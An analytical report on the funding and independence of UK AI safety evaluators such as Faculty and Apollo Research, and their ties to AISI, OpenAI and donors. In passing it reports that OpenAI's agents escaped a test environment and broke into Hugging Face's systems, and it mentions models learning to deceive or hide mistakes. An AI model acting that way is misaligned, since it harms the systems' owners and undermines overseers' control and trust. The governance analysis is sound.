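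Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol who studies public procurement, told the Guardian that firms with as many AI interests as Faculty had "questions to answer" about how they kept their advice to AISI unbiased. He also asked how they avoided using what they learned there in the rest of their business, and warned that Britain was relying on technology firms to restrain themselves. Natalie Bennett, a Green peer, objected that one company was winning many government AI contracts while also testing models for AISI.

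Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade, including on countering terrorism and child sexual abuse, and that its defence work helped its partners build "safer, more robust solutions". It said it had rigorous ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. DSIT would not comment on individual commercial contracts. The public therefore had only Faculty's account of how it managed its conflicts of interest, although it was DSIT's job, as the customer, to check.

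The Guardian disclosed in the article that its ultimate owner, the Scott Trust, invests in Mercuri VC, a venture capital firm with a minority stake in Faculty. Bad publicity for Faculty would, if anything, have cost the trust money, so the stake is no reason to doubt the story.

Press coverage focused on Faculty's drone work, but that is the weaker part of the case against the firm. AISI tests general-purpose models, mostly language models, and a firm that helps drones track objects gains little from telling AISI that a chatbot is safe. People can object to military AI on moral grounds without thinking that it biases safety tests.

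Faculty's relationship with OpenAI is a bigger problem. The firm resold OpenAI's models, advised clients on using them and tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. Meanwhile, AISI was paying Faculty to map the weaknesses of "selected closed-source advanced AI systems", which DSIT did not name (Contracts Finder, 2024). If OpenAI's were among them, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in a product it sold. The government had earlier defended Faculty by saying "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". But a reseller can also lose money if a government body finds that its supplier's model is unsafe.

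The ownership term in the December 2024 order partly addresses Sanchez-Graells's worry that a supplier could reuse its knowledge, but it would do much less to stop Faculty from reusing what its staff remembered. There is no public evidence that Faculty gave AISI biased advice or misused what it learned.

The story doesn't seem to have hurt the firm. Faculty's van der Lem later told Sifted that many people had got in touch and "treated it as an advert". A year after the article, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty and make Warner its chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Anyone repeating Sanchez-Graells's questions now would be asking a multinational consultancy with many more clients.

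### Has a supplier criticised the government in public?

No London supplier seems to have publicly attacked AISI, or ministers' AI policy, while AISI was paying it. Arcadia came closest in its Manifund appeal, where it complained about money but did not question what AISI was doing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has been much blunter, and in 2024 it criticised AISI's methods while working on a publicly funded study of evaluations. But AISI was not its customer, and the institute's core funding meant it could afford to lose a project.

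Some of the sharpest comments on AISI have come from people who do not sell it anything. After AISI changed its name in February 2025, the AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected that AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory showed a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. It argued that these models were a security risk because they were so vulnerable to cyberattack. Apollo, Faculty and Advai all knew enough to comment on that argument, and Faculty and Advai also had defence customers.

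Suppliers' public silence is weak evidence of pressure. Apollo wants governments to worry about models that deceive people, and AISI does, so Apollo may have had little to complain about. Suppliers can also complain in private, and Pattern Labs, for example, met someone from AISI every week. In October 2025, AISI even paid the French group SaferAI to review AISI's own risk methods, though it is unclear whether the review will be made public.

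Apollo has been readier to criticise how AI companies run their tests. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models. The criticism applied to how OpenAI, among others, used outside testers, and OpenAI was Apollo's most visible customer. Apollo kept that customer, and less than two months later the two announced a pilot with much deeper access. It would be useful to know whether AISI would react as well to public criticism.

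### Money from AI companies

An evaluator that works for AI companies depends on the firms it tests for access to their models and often for income. The conflict of interest is more direct than with AISI, because a bad result could delay a product or embarrass the customer.

Companies can also control what the public hears. METR (2026) began its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR said this was because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing the review, but readers can't know whether it changed the post.

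Apollo's pilot with OpenAI has better terms for publication. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish its own conclusions and describe the conditions it worked under, but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo could therefore announce that training rewards a model for hiding its mistakes but be unable to show the transcripts behind that finding, so other researchers would have to trust Apollo.

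Apollo will see far more than an ordinary outside tester. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists relevant code and training data, results from training runs, and unfinished models. Access covers only the models, periods and questions the two sides have agreed. OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or for technical reasons, though it agreed not to hide data just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, but Apollo can suggest people.

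OpenAI gave other evaluators different terms. METR can decide what to investigate in one of its two studies. Goodfire, where Apollo's former interpretability team went, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so the public may learn little from its work.

Apollo Research has also shown that it can say no to a company, as it did to Anthropic over Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator with several customers can do that once, but it would be harder if most of its income came from that company.

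### Money from donors

Philanthropic money lets an evaluator avoid depending on AISI or the AI companies, but most of it comes from a few funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been a main donor to both Apollo and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. If it stopped funding AI safety, several London groups would be in financial trouble at the same time. Losing AISI as a client would do less damage to Apollo or the Centre than losing this donor.

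Donors also choose subjects. Open Philanthropy invited nonprofits and companies to propose projects on problems with AI evaluations, such as outside testers' limited access to models. Applicants could suggest their own projects, but these had to fit its themes. The funder's general grants leave more freedom, because the recipient isn't paid for one particular study. Donors rarely own the results, so a group that relies on donations can usually publish what it likes.

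| | AISI's contracts | AI companies | Large donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | AISI sets the specification | The company agrees the questions, with some exceptions | Wide for general grants, narrower for themed calls |
| Publishing | AISI may own the results | The company may review the text or limit the evidence | Usually up to the recipient |
| Criticising the payer | No clear case in London | Apollo has criticised how companies use testers | Little evidence either way |
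| Conflicts of interest | Ministers want both safe AI and AI investment | The payer sells the product under test | A few funders support much of the field |
| Access to unreleased models | Often, but it depends on the companies | Can be deep | None |

### Does government money buy independence from AI companies?

The best argument for relying on the AI Security Institute (AISI) is that an evaluator it pays does not have to please the model's maker. AISI says evaluations by governments and other third parties will often have more legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) similarly described AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts they would face in industry.

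AISI doesn't sell a chatbot, so it loses no revenue if a model fails a test. A London group that builds a deception test for AISI can make the test as hard as it likes without worrying that the developer will hire someone more lenient next time. AISI can probably do most for its suppliers' independence by paying them to choose and study risks that companies would prefer to leave alone.

But AISI can only pass on the independence it has. It needs the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and it doesn't get information about how leading models are trained. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI couldn't properly test the final version to check, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained. AISI was free to say that it hadn't verified the fix, but the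 public still had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

Apollo's pilot has the opposite trade-off, with more access but less freedom to publish the evidence. If a model learns during training to deceive people, an evaluator that cannot see the training may miss it, even with a generous government contract.

The government isn't neutral about AI companies either. Ministers want them to invest in Britain, and OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project. This conflict of interest remains even though AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a personal one, according to The Star.

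An evaluator is probably better off with both the government and companies as customers than with either alone. AISI can pay for the tests that companies don't want, and the companies can let evaluators see what AISI can't. But working for the companies creates the conflicts of interest that worried Sanchez-Graells.

### Which safeguards would help?

An income cap would limit the share of a supplier's income that could come from one customer. British auditors already work under a similar rule. Their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, makes a firm give up a listed client that regularly supplies more than 10 per cent of its fees. The same rule for AISI's suppliers would suit Faculty and hurt the nonprofits. A group would need an annual income of about £2.3 million to take on a contract like the £232,518 one for test tasks, and Apollo probably had less than that in its first year. A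 cap would therefore push AISI towards large firms with many clients, which are the most likely to have conflicts of interest. It might make sense later, when the evaluators are bigger.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes the organisation's conflict-of-interest policy. Apollo asks for a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It won't accept separate grants or investment from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. If Faculty had published similar rules, the public would have had more than a spokesperson's assurance to rely on in January 2025.

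Apollo's rules, however, don't limit any one customer's share of its income or commit it to publishing what each customer pays. They also don't deal clearly with money that arrives through an intermediary, such as Apollo's grant from the industry-run AI Safety Fund. The grant may comply with the rule because the fund isn't a company that Apollo evaluates, but some readers will think it comes close to a breach.

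Apollo Research's investors are a newer complication. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation, it reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, already an adviser to Apollo, took the seat. He can object and resign in public, but he can't win a vote alone. Apollo will add a second mission director when the board grows to six.

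Rights to publish would help most relative to what AISI would give up. AISI could let a supplier publish its conclusions after a fixed period, withholding only the details that would help an attacker. OpenAI has accepted something similar from Apollo, so a government body that wants public trust could hardly call it impossible. Evaluators would still keep some things secret for their own reasons. Apollo starts every new project at its highest level of privacy, and someone has to make the case for relaxing it. Outsiders would struggle to tell a customer's censorship from an evaluator's caution unless the evaluator says which it was, as METR did.

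A group with government contracts in Britain, the United States and the European Union could lose one and carry on. Apollo is moving that way with its American offices and its work on European rules. But governments may share blind spots, and some won't let a supplier work for foreigners on secret projects. The quarrel over American models in September 2026 also showed that allied governments can get in each other's way.

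The Alignment Project pools money from several funders, but AISI still had the most control over what the project paid for. A pool would do more for independence if an independent panel made every decision and companies had no say in which grants their money paid for. Such a pool would suit research more than urgent tests, because choosing projects takes months.

Laws requiring audits could give evaluators income that doesn't depend on AISI or on companies' goodwill. Under an Illinois law signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an auditing group led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, supported the bill and argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that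 companies don't make public.

Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, which should make it easier for an evaluator to turn down bad terms from any one developer. But because developers will choose their own auditors, one that dislikes a firm's findings may be able to switch to another the next year. A London group that wanted to use this work to end its dependence on AISI would need its own conflict-of-interest rules before signing its first contract.
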